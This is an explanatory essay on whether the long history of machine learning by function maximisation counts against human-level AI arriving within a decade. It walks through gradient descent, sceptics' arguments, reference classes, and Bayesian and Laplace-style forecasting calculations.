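# Does the long record of machine learning by function maximisation count against human-level AI arriving soon?

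## What function maximisation is and what the argument says

Function maximisation means searching for the settings that make a formula's value as high as possible. Nearly all machine learning works this way. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program improves from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers choose a formula that scores the program, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the score.

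Some sceptics argue that because researchers have had computers maximise functions for decades without producing anything close to human intelligence, nobody should expect the same methods to produce it soon. Such intelligence in a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, meaning a system that can do virtually any intellectual task a human can. "Soon", or "near-term", means within about ten years of the forecast under discussion. The argument has no canonical text. Sceptics make it in essays and interviews, and their conclusions differ.

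### How a machine maximises a function

An objective function is a formula that gives each possible setting of a program a single score. Training changes the setting to improve that score. When the score measures error, so that lower is better, researchers call the function a loss. Minimising a function f is the same as maximising −f, so the direction makes no difference to the method. For example, if f takes the values 5, 2 and 9 at three settings, then −f takes the values −5, −2 and −9, and the second setting gives both the lowest value of f and the highest value of −f.

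A small case shows the procedure. Take three points, (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4), and look for the straight line y = ax + b that passes closest to them. The settings are the slope a and the intercept b. The method of least squares scores a line by adding up the squares of its vertical misses:

L(a, b) = (1 − b)² + (3 − a − b)² + (4 − 2a − b)²

Gradient descent can start with a = 0 and b = 0, a flat line along the axis. This line misses the points by 1, 3 and 4, so the loss is 1 + 9 + 16 = 26. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each setting rises. At the starting line, it is −22 for a and −16 for b. Both rates are negative, so raising either setting lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every setting a small distance against its rate of change. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 2.2 and b becomes 1.6. The new line misses by 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0, and the loss falls from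 26 to 5.

A second step reduces the loss to about 1.07. Further steps settle on a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of about 1.17, where the loss is about 0.17, the lowest any straight line can achieve on these points. If the step size had been 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first step would have overshot and raised the loss to 90.

For a line, algebra gives the best settings directly, so the steps are unnecessary. There is no such shortcut for a neural network, which is a web of simple computing units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, whereas a line has two settings. Training it still means measuring the loss, finding the gradient, taking a small step and repeating.

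Least squares also has a second reading, which carries over to language. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, note that the settings least squares picks are those that make the observed data most probable. (This holds if the misses scatter in a bell curve.) Training a language model follows the same principle, with text as the data. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at that position, known as the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. If the word was "all", the loss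 is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is about 2.53. Over a passage with T predictions, training minimises the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

A gradient step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the true word more probability next time. If the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.60, its loss drops from 0.82 to 0.51. Lowering the average loss is the same as raising the probability the model gives the whole text.

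Reinforcement learning looks different at first, because it concerns actions and there may be no correct answer to copy. The program acts, receives a score called a reward, and changes its behaviour so as to collect more of it. Since chance enters into both the actions and their results, the objective is an average over what might happen, the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here θ stands for all the settings, each r is the reward at one step, and E means the average over possible runs. Suppose the task is an arithmetic problem about slices of pizza whose answer is 48, and the reward is 1 for reaching 48 and 0 otherwise. A model that reaches 48 in three attempts out of ten has an expected reward of 0.3. Training makes the lines of reasoning that ended in 48 more likely, which raises the expected reward.

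Today's language models go through both kinds of training. In the August 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages. Pretraining is next-word prediction on enormous amounts of web text. Instruction tuning is more prediction, on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment trains the model towards the response that a person or another model picked as the better of a pair. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. Jurafsky and Martin caution that companies with closed models do not publish the details. Still, each stage in this outline has a score and a procedure for improving it.

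This description has two limits. First, the score that training improves is only a stand-in for what people want. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with two curves, one for error on the training examples and one for error on new cases, whose lowest points are at different settings. Second, a finished language model's weights stay fixed when someone types in a question, but examples in the prompt can still improve its answers. Jurafsky and Martin call this improvement, which involves no gradient step, in-context learning.

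### The premises and the usual reply

Set out in order, the argument is this:

1. Current AI techniques work by maximising an explicit objective function.
2. Researchers have used techniques of this kind for decades.
3. In that time the techniques have not approached human-level intelligence.
4. Therefore nobody should extrapolate from them to AGI in the near term.

The usual reply takes one sentence: that a method has not succeeded so far does not prove that it cannot succeed.

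The first premise is largely undisputed. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, wrote in KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch* (2016) that learning from labelled examples and reinforcement learning both assume that success amounts to maximising a single number, and that someone knows in advance what that number is. The four training stages above also fit this description, though they came into general use later.

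How many "decades" the record covers depends on which methods one counts. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that learned by correcting its mistakes, dates from the late 1950s. Backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient for a network with several layers, became widespread after 1986. Modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, developed between about 2006 and 2017, the year of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But learning from data was out of fashion for much of that time. By Jurafsky and Martin's account, approaches based on hand-written symbols and rules dominated AI from about 1965 to the early 1990s. So the record is roughly two centuries long for fitting curves, nearly seventy years for machines that learn, forty for networks trained by backpropagation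 and twenty at most for deep ones. A sceptic who wants a long record has to include methods that look little like present ones.

Whether the premise that the techniques have not approached human-level intelligence is true depends on the date and on how human-level intelligence is defined. In the essay *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Tobias Baumann defines AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can, but he prefers to test whether autonomous machines contribute at least half of the global economy. Machines might pass the first test years before the second. The research group AI Impacts defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its list of published arguments, *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, uses this definition and draws on sources from 2019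 and earlier.

Some sceptics are concerned with whether machines understand what they are doing, rather than how well they perform. The nearest thing to a plain statement of the argument comes from *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, a 2022 set of interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement who doubted that AI endangers human survival or thought their movement overrated the issue. One of them held that AI lacks the drive that the need to survive gave to evolution. The interviewer asked whether training algorithms could supply it. The sceptic did not know, but said that people had been running such algorithms for decades and that "they are still idiots", because a program that detects cancer does not know that it is looking at cancer; it finds a pattern in a set of pixels. That complaint could apply even to a program that outperformed every radiologist. AI Impacts deliberately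 leaves such complaints out of its list, following the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that systems with human-level output would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent inside. The forecast at issue here is about what machines will be able to do, so the relevant version of the argument is the one about performance.

### Impossible, improbable soon, or unsupported

The reply that failure so far proves nothing is correct, but it only answers the claim that AGI by these methods is impossible, and most sceptics conclude something weaker. One of the 2022 interviewees said that general AI would not be "impossible forever", and complained only that people worried about AI play down how hard it will be to get from narrow systems to general ones.

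Baumann concludes that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. The essay disputes the claim that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and Baumann puts the chance at no more than 1–2%. This estimate is compatible with believing that the methods will eventually succeed, since someone could be nearly certain of AGI by 2100 and still give it a 1% chance of arriving in the coming decade. Baumann already grants that AGI could arrive soon, so an opponent has to show that the odds should be higher.

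A third, still weaker conclusion is that some particular optimistic forecast lacks support. Another interviewee in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* objected to the inference that superintelligence is near because GPT-3, a 2020 language model, wrote fluent prose. The interviewee thought that current algorithms capture statistical relationships, that general intelligence requires these and something more, and that nobody knows what the missing ingredient is. On this view, success at capturing statistical relationships is no evidence of how far away the missing ingredient is. Philosophers call this type of objection an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason for believing something without supplying a reason to believe the opposite. A forecaster who gave AGI a 30% chance mainly because of GPT-3, and who accepts the objection, should return to whatever odds seemed right before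 GPT-3, which might have been 5% or 25%. AI Impacts also excludes objections of this type, such as the charge that people have overstated recent progress, because it lists only positive reasons to think that current methods will fall short.

The phrase "nobody should extrapolate" in the argument's last line can mean either that extrapolation is a bad guide, which leaves the odds of AGI soon unchanged, or that AGI soon is unlikely, which lowers them. To get from the first claim to the second, the argument needs a reason to think that decades without success are evidence about the next ten years.

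### Judging from outside and from inside

We can look for such a reason by taking an outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, or an inside view, which judges it by how it works in detail. AI Impacts cites a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo for this distinction. The paper was about business forecasts and risk-taking, but the distinction suits arguments about AI well.

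| View | Argument in the list | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Innate knowledge | Intelligence relies on prior knowledge that no current technique can learn, evolve or write in by hand |
| Inside | Data hunger | Reaching human level would take more data than anyone can generate or collect |
| Inside | Missing capacities | Current methods cannot readily produce causal models, the combining of meanings, abstract rules, hierarchical structure, transfer between tasks or common sense |
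| Outside | Lack of progress | Tasks that researchers set decades ago, such as deft handling by a robot arm and open-ended question answering, remain unsolved |
| Outside | Past predictions | Earlier researchers wrongly expected the methods of their day to reach human level |
| Outside | Other fields | Some fields took centuries to crack, and AI may be one of them |

In its plain form, the argument from decades of function maximisation is an outside view, similar to the entries on lack of progress and past predictions. It covers more methods than the list does, because AI Impacts uses "current methods" to mean techniques already known, with no qualitatively new ideas. A technique invented in 2035 could contain a very new idea and still work by maximising an objective function. Showing that today's methods will fall short would therefore not show that function maximisation will, which is what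 a sceptic who points to the whole history of the approach is claiming.

In the inside version, the question is what about maximising a stated score would stop a program from becoming generally intelligent. None of the entries in the list is about the objective function itself, but Lipton addresses it in a 2016 KDnuggets article. In Lipton's account, machine learning has succeeded on problems where the score is undisputed and easy to write down, like winning at Go or labelling a picture correctly. Nobody can write down the score for a good doctor, who weighs keeping a limb against a longer life and may answer differently for different patients. Conversation is no easier to score, since a program that maximised a listener's engagement might do so by insulting them.

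Different evidence bears on each version. Lipton's examples in 2016 included conversation programs that could not keep up with an average ten-year-old. Later language models made that example out of date, regardless of what had happened in the previous sixty years. A claim based on the sixty-year record is weaker if the early attempts differed from present ones in an important way, such as in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system).

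## The case that the record counts against AGI soon

Sceptics who take the outside view often start with failed forecasts, and one of the earliest concerned the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory's magazine that they would soon see a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The perceptron was then a theory and a simulation on an IBM 704 computer.

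The article's main example is telling squares from circles. Rosenblatt calculated that a small perceptron, after training on 100 of each, would correctly classify 92% of the shapes it had already seen and 85% of new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7%. If no experimenter supplied the right responses, a perceptron of this design ended up giving the same response to everything. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a bolder claim from the same year, that engineers could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their own existence.

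Rosenblatt also expected perceptrons to recognise letters, human profiles, types of aircraft and, with slight changes, speech. Neural networks now do all of this, but they did not overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. He was roughly right about what such machines could learn to do, but it took about half a century longer than he expected.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the best-known failed forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical settings and in face-to-face service. Another popular quotation is probably spurious. In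 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

Other forecasts from the period are genuine and did fail. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that in 1978 machines would start designing better machines and set off an explosion of progress. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. But not everyone was so optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% later than that.

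These failures are stronger evidence if they represent many separate mistakes. Muehlhauser found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow commercial tasks. So the experts' failed forecasts of AGI come largely from one generation, and most of that generation's programs did not learn by maximising anything. Simon's error is evidence that people misjudge AI, but it is weak evidence about function maximisation in particular.

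Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, extends the point to learning methods. He describes the same cycle of optimistic predictions, disappointment and reassessment for direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable when people made them, so Chalmers concludes from their failure that the problem is harder than it looked. He thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. He took the record as a reason to expect a delay, but still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one-half.

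### Baumann's argument from the pace of research

*Thoughts on short timelines*, Tobias Baumann's essay of late 2018, relies on the pace of research instead of old forecasts. It first extrapolates from milestones that mark serious progress towards general intelligence, leaving out ordinary good results. Baumann argued that if AGI were less than ten years away, such milestones ought to be arriving all the time. The latest candidate was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Baumann doubted that even this was exceptional. More than two years had since passed without anything comparable. Baumann concluded that the current rate of progress would not produce AGI in ten years.

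Progress could still speed up. AI systems might begin to improve themselves, but Baumann thinks they could hardly accelerate research much before they were highly intelligent, which leaves the question of how they would get that far. A sudden jump is also unlikely, because technologies that improve by degrees and attract heavy investment, such as cars and computer memory, have mostly advanced smoothly. It is even less likely if intelligence is a collection of many skills, because many of them would have to improve at once. More money could help, but excitement about AI was already high in 2018, and Baumann added that some observers expected interest to decline. Money also does not quickly produce more talented researchers.

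Baumann also objects to giving AGI a 10% chance simply because nobody knows the future. The same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a breakdown of the world's financial system. If twenty independent events each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening within the decade would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and there is no historical basis for expecting upheaval on that scale. Baumann therefore argues that ignorance should lead to a much lower probability for each event. He also cites financial markets, where investors with money at stake showed no sign of expecting AGI soon. Together, these considerations lead him to the estimate of at most 1–2%.

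The argument depends on observers recognising a milestone when it appears, and in this case they did not. The paper that introduced the transformer came out in June 2017, midway through the period when Baumann saw nothing to match AlphaGo. Its importance became clear only after others had built on it. Two quiet years are therefore weaker evidence than Baumann assumes. Baumann's doubts about money also look mistaken, because investment in AI has grown enormously since 2018. The forecast is still open because its ten-year period ends in late 2028.

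Some of the essay's first readers objected to the period Baumann had chosen. One commented that computing for AI had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012. Another argued that nearly all the important progress had come in the previous ten years, and put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20% or more. A third replied that graphs covering longer periods showed fairly steady improvement even before 2009.

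Baumann's example of a result that would be ground-breaking is a program that plays many board or video games well after training on only one. Researchers have mostly trained programs on many games at once instead. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm, after training on examples of each. In 2024 DeepMind tested an agent called SIMA on video games left out of its training. On average, an agent trained on all the other games did nearly as well on the missing one as an agent trained only on that game. SIMA did transfer what it had learned, but from many games instead of one, and it was tested on instructions that take about ten seconds to carry out, such as climbing a ladder, which falls short of playing a game well.

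Language models arguably come closer to the advanced transfer between domains that Baumann wanted. They pretrain on one task, predicting the next word, and can then translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. A sceptic can answer that the training text already contained translations, programs and solved problems, so the models never had to work outside the domain they trained on.

### What the 2022 sceptics drew from the record

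Several of the people Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reasoned much as Baumann did. One held that the speed of AI development so far does not justify expecting human-level AI any time soon. Another likened people worried about AI in 2022 to those who worried when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, because little had changed since then except that statistical learning algorithms had improved. A translator recalled decades of predictions that machines would take over translation, and still had to fix the machines' errors at work. The translator concluded that timing is hard to judge, which is a reason for wide uncertainty rather than confidence that AGI is far away.

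The interviewee who complained that training algorithms had run "for decades" without understanding anything also said that AI would never be able to communicate with patients as a good clinician does. The interviewee added that an AI asked when AGI would arrive would always repeat an expert's answer instead of working out a reasonable one. These claims are more useful than the complaint about understanding because a machine's performance could refute them.

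The interviews are useful for learning how sceptics argue, but they are poor evidence of expert opinion. Trötzmüller recruited only sceptics and did not count how often each argument came up. More than half of the interviewees did no professional work with AI.

### Brooks and the sciences that took a century

Rodney Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), he bases his scepticism on how long other hard problems took. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method 48 years earlier, in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide use. For more than sixty years, people had predicted that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop,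 even though anyone who could turn lead into gold would have become rich. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder than any of these and will take hundreds of years.

He chose slow cases, but other advances came quickly. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists had a working reactor by the end of 1942. Even gravitational waves are an awkward example for a sceptic, because anyone judging by the record in 2014 would have seen 98 years of failure, just one year before success. The lesson also depends on the starting date. Adding 99 years to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, gives 2055, while adding them to the first mathematical model of a neuron, in 1943, gives 2042. If the 1986 paper that revived neural networks with backpropagation corresponds to Weiss's sketch, adding another 48 years gives 2034, which is less than ten years away. None of these dates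 is a forecast.

Brooks has also published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He posted it on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) finds that the list has held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around an ordinary cluttered American home before 2026, and he knew of no such demonstration when the year began. By the summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) was settling some predictions early. He had said that nobody would deploy a robot before 2028 that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, or one that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door. He already counts both predictions as correct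 because he sees no real progress towards either kind of robot.

His longer predictions are still open. He expects no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none to understand human existence as a six-year-old does before 2050.

This is a good record, with two qualifications. Most entries give a year "no earlier than" which something will happen, so they fail only if it happens sooner. And the successes in robotics mainly concern physical skill, whereas AGI is usually defined in terms of intellectual tasks, on which Brooks has fewer successes. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models, and they are themselves deep networks.

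Brooks is also the author of the clearest recent statement of the record-based view. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people get dates wrong because they confuse processes that run at different speeds:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can build up in months.
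- Mass adoption usually takes twenty years or more, even for software. Programmers started the free operating system Linux in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.
- Reshaping the world economy takes more than fifty years of use on a large scale.

By his count, neural network research took sixty years to produce today's language models, and people declared the approach a failure many times during those years.

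When a reader asked whether generative AI was making these cycles shorter, Brooks called the idea the "this time is different" mistake. He said people had made it about every technology in his examples, and that only the wish to live in a special time supported it. In his January review, he writes that language models learn which words are likely to come next, not facts about the world, so they make things up convincingly. He grants that coding assistants have made real progress, but calls programming a narrow field and thinks that controls around the models now matter more than extra training. Over fifty years he has watched a series of hype cycles in which people expected one technology to deliver every ability they might want, and he thinks the present one is the craziest.

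Brooks's reply to the reader puts the burden of proof on whoever expects an exception, as an outside view should. But he could have given the same reply about a technology that really was an exception, so the reply doesn't help us judge whether AI is one. His figures for adoption and economic change are also relevant mainly to Baumann's economic test for AGI, not to what machines can do.

Only the research time scale affects when the ability itself arrives, and the research in Brooks's own example succeeded. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, ten to twenty years of work would put a solid demonstration between 2036 and 2046 at the earliest. If it needs only improvements to existing methods, the wait could be shorter, since Brooks says that major improvements come about every six months once a technology works in the laboratory.

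### Which record to count

Every argument in this section bases its odds on a reference class, a set of cases that supposedly resemble AI today. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) observe in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that people who use the outside view rarely justify grouping cases together, beyond saying that they look similar. Today's systems belong to many classes, and these imply different odds.

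| Reference class | Record by 2026 | Results | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function maximisation | About 220 years, from least squares | Curve fitting for most of the period | Tiny, if every year counts equally |
| AI research of all kinds | 70 years, from the Dartmouth workshop | Repeated booms and disappointments | Low |
| Neural networks | 68 years, from the perceptron | Long periods of neglect, then success with images and language | Unclear; depends on whether the stalls or the revivals carry more weight |
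| Transformer language models | 9 years | Fast improvement across many tasks | Substantial, if the improvement continues |
| Hard scientific problems, as Brooks selects them | Decades to millennia | Late success, or none yet | Low |

None of these classes has produced AGI, but they differ in how long they have gone without producing it and in what happened during that time. A formula that estimates the odds of success from a run of failures, such as Laplace's rule, gives very different odds after 220 years of failure than after nine.

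The longest record is the easiest to dismiss as evidence against AGI arriving soon. For the first century and a half, people fitted curves by hand to find the orbits of comets or to survey land. Nobody was trying to build a mind, so those years contain no failed attempts at AGI.

An optimist will prefer the shortest record, but that choice has misled people before, because a young method nearly always has a short and successful history. Expert systems had such a history in the 1980s. According to a textbook history cited by Muehlhauser, one expert system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the chemical company DuPont soon had 100 in use and 500 more in development. Anyone who judged expert systems by their own record would have expected the success to continue. A sceptic can therefore propose AI methods at the height of their early success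 as a better reference class than "function maximisation". That class includes the perceptron, the first symbolic programs and expert systems, all of which stalled far short of human level.

That is the best version of the outside view, though it rests on only a few cases. Those cases are also narrower than language models. Digital's program, for example, only put together orders for computer systems. Neural networks also recovered after stalling. By Brooks's account, researchers had abandoned them three times by the end of the 1990s, and each time they came back.

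Another problem with counting in years is that the total partly reflects fashion and funding. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a historical pattern by asking whether it would survive if events had gone slightly differently. If researchers had ignored neural networks for another twenty years after 1986, the record of failure would now be twenty years longer, but the method would be no worse.

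Choosing between the classes requires deciding which features of the methods matter: the objective function they share, the design of the network, or the amount of data and computing behind it. That is a judgement about how the methods work, so the outside view depends on an inside view at its first step. The best sceptical forecast of the early years also came from an inside view. Armstrong and colleagues find that the experts behind the Dartmouth workshop should have been the most reliable guides of their time, but that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, proved far more accurate. Dreyfus based his 1965 critique on the argument that human skill depends on background know-how that programmers could not write down as rules, rather than on AI's record, which then covered less than ten years under that name.

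## How much decades of failure should lower the odds

The reply is right that a lack of success does not prove impossibility. Showing that a method can never reach a goal requires a reason that covers every future attempt, such as a law of physics or a mathematical proof, and even a very long list of past attempts does not provide one.

But an inventor who has spent forty years on a perpetual-motion machine could give the same reply. It is true whether the chance of success is one in two or one in a billion, so it doesn't help us estimate that chance. Most sceptics claim only that AGI is unlikely soon, and to answer them an optimist has to say how much the failures should lower the odds.

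### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Absence of evidence is generally evidence of absence, despite the proverb that says otherwise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes. Your present confidence in a claim is an average of the confidence you would have after seeing some piece of evidence and the confidence you would have after looking and not seeing it. So if seeing it would raise your confidence, not seeing it has to lower it. An AGI built by function maximisation would have shown that the method works, so the absence of one must count against the method at least slightly.

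In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober examines the proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One of his examples is gaps in the fossil record. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that forms intermediate between two species certainly lived if the species share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of having lived if they do not. Suppose also that fossils are so rare that searchers have only a 1% chance of finding an intermediate if any lived. Finding one is then twice as probable if the species share an ancestor (1% against 0.5%). Finding none has a probability of 99% if they share an ancestor and 99.5% if they do not, a ratio of 0.995,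 so it is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

Nunley, a critic of the asymmetry, accepts common ancestry but thinks that Sober does not answer the most serious challenge from the fossil record (*Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*). Weak evidence can also add up. With the figures above, about 140 separate searches that all found nothing would halve the odds of a shared ancestor.

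Seventy disappointing years of AI research could add up in the same way, but only if the failures were independent tests. If every project before 1990 failed because computers were too slow, researchers learned little from the later failures that they hadn't already learned from the earlier ones.

### Two observers and one record

Bayes' rule turns these ideas into a calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that function maximisation can reach AGI, given enough time and resources, and let F be the fact that it has not done so by now. Then

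P(H given F) = P(F given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(F given H) × P(H) + P(F given not-H) × P(not-H)]

If the method cannot reach AGI, failure so far was certain, so P(F given not-H) is 1. Suppose two observers both started out giving H a 50% chance.

One of them believes that a method capable of reaching AGI would have had an 80% chance of getting there by now, so failure had a probability of only 20% if H is true. The rule gives 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or 0.1 ÷ 0.6, so the record lowers this observer's probability for H from 50% to about 17%.

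The other observer thinks that even a method that works would have had only a 5% chance of success by now, because the problem is hard and computers were weak for most of the period. The probability that the method works is then 0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or 0.475 ÷ 0.975, which is about 49%, so seventy years of failure have barely lowered it from 50%.

The two agree about the history and the starting odds. They disagree about how likely success was by 2026 if the method works, which cannot be determined from the length of the record. A sceptic who relies on the record therefore has to argue that, if the method works, AGI should have arrived already. That argument is awkward for many sceptics, who also tend to think that AGI is extremely hard.

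Even if a working method would probably have succeeded by now, its failure to do so does not establish that it probably does not work. Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that this form of argument is invalid, because an observation can be improbable under a hypothesis without making the hypothesis improbable. Suppose that the first observer had begun with 95% confidence in H instead of 50%, perhaps because of a good theoretical argument. Failure would still have had a probability of only 20% if H were true, but confidence in H would fall only to about 79%. Sober adds that evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and does not count for or against a hypothesis in isolation. So the sceptic also needs a rival hypothesis that made the failure more probable, and has to say how plausible that rival was to begin with.

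### Laplace's rule

Bayes' rule as used so far concerns whether the method can ever work. A forecast for the next ten years needs a chance per year, and the oldest recipe for getting one from a run of identical results comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, this person considers every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. It follows that after n trials, s of them successful, the probability that the next one succeeds is

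(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The effect is the same as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure already on the books.

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a trial for AGI, there are 70 failures and no successes by the end of 2026, so the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, about 12%.

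This figure is surprisingly high for one based only on a record of failure, and it is many times Baumann's 1–2%. It is high because the rule starts out too optimistic, and seventy years of failure have only partly corrected that. Before any research had taken place, the rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, which nobody at Dartmouth had grounds to believe. Counting each month as a trial instead of each year raises the chance for the first decade to 99%, though nothing about the problem has changed.

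### Davidson's repair

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, kept Laplace's approach and replaced the starting point. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which also published Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts. His version has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance, judged before work begins, that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
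- The number of virtual successes fixes how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. These are the imaginary successes in Laplace's bookkeeping, and the more there are, the less each real failure matters.
- The start date is the point from which failures count.
- The trial definition says what a trial is: a year, for instance, or some increase in the number of researchers.

If the first-trial probability is 1/m and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

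1 ÷ (m + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2 and v is 1. To choose v, Davidson compared how much different values would lower a reasonable person's probability estimate after repeated failures. Someone who started at 1/100 and saw fifty failures would drop to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. He thought the drop to 1/600 was far too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, so he chose a value between 0.5 and 1.

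The first-trial probability is the most important input and the hardest to estimate. Davidson used several kinds of precedent. From ambitious goals of established sciences, which he considered the most relevant, he inferred a probability of at least 1/3000 and perhaps as much as 1/50. His list of eleven successes of this kind had a median completion time of 75 years, but he warned that it was biased towards fields that had succeeded. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that he inferred a ceiling of about 1/130. About one in 170 well-known mathematical conjectures is resolved each year, though he doubted that AGI is much like a conjecture. He chose 1/300 as his central figure and thought that anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable. These estimates depend on which cases he treated as comparable, and he described each argument as fairly weak.

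A first-trial probability of 1/300, with one virtual success, means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of effort. The chance for the first ten years is 10/309, or about 3.2%. After seventy years of failure, the yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/370, and the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. Seventy years without AGI therefore lower the ten-year chance by about 0.6 percentage points.

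The same calculation for other starting points shows who has most to learn from the record:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Decades of failure should lower the odds far more for early optimists than for people who always gave low odds. I. J. Good expected self-improving machines soon, so he had reason to revise his view a great deal. Someone who expected the work to take a thousand years would not have been surprised by seventy years of failure.

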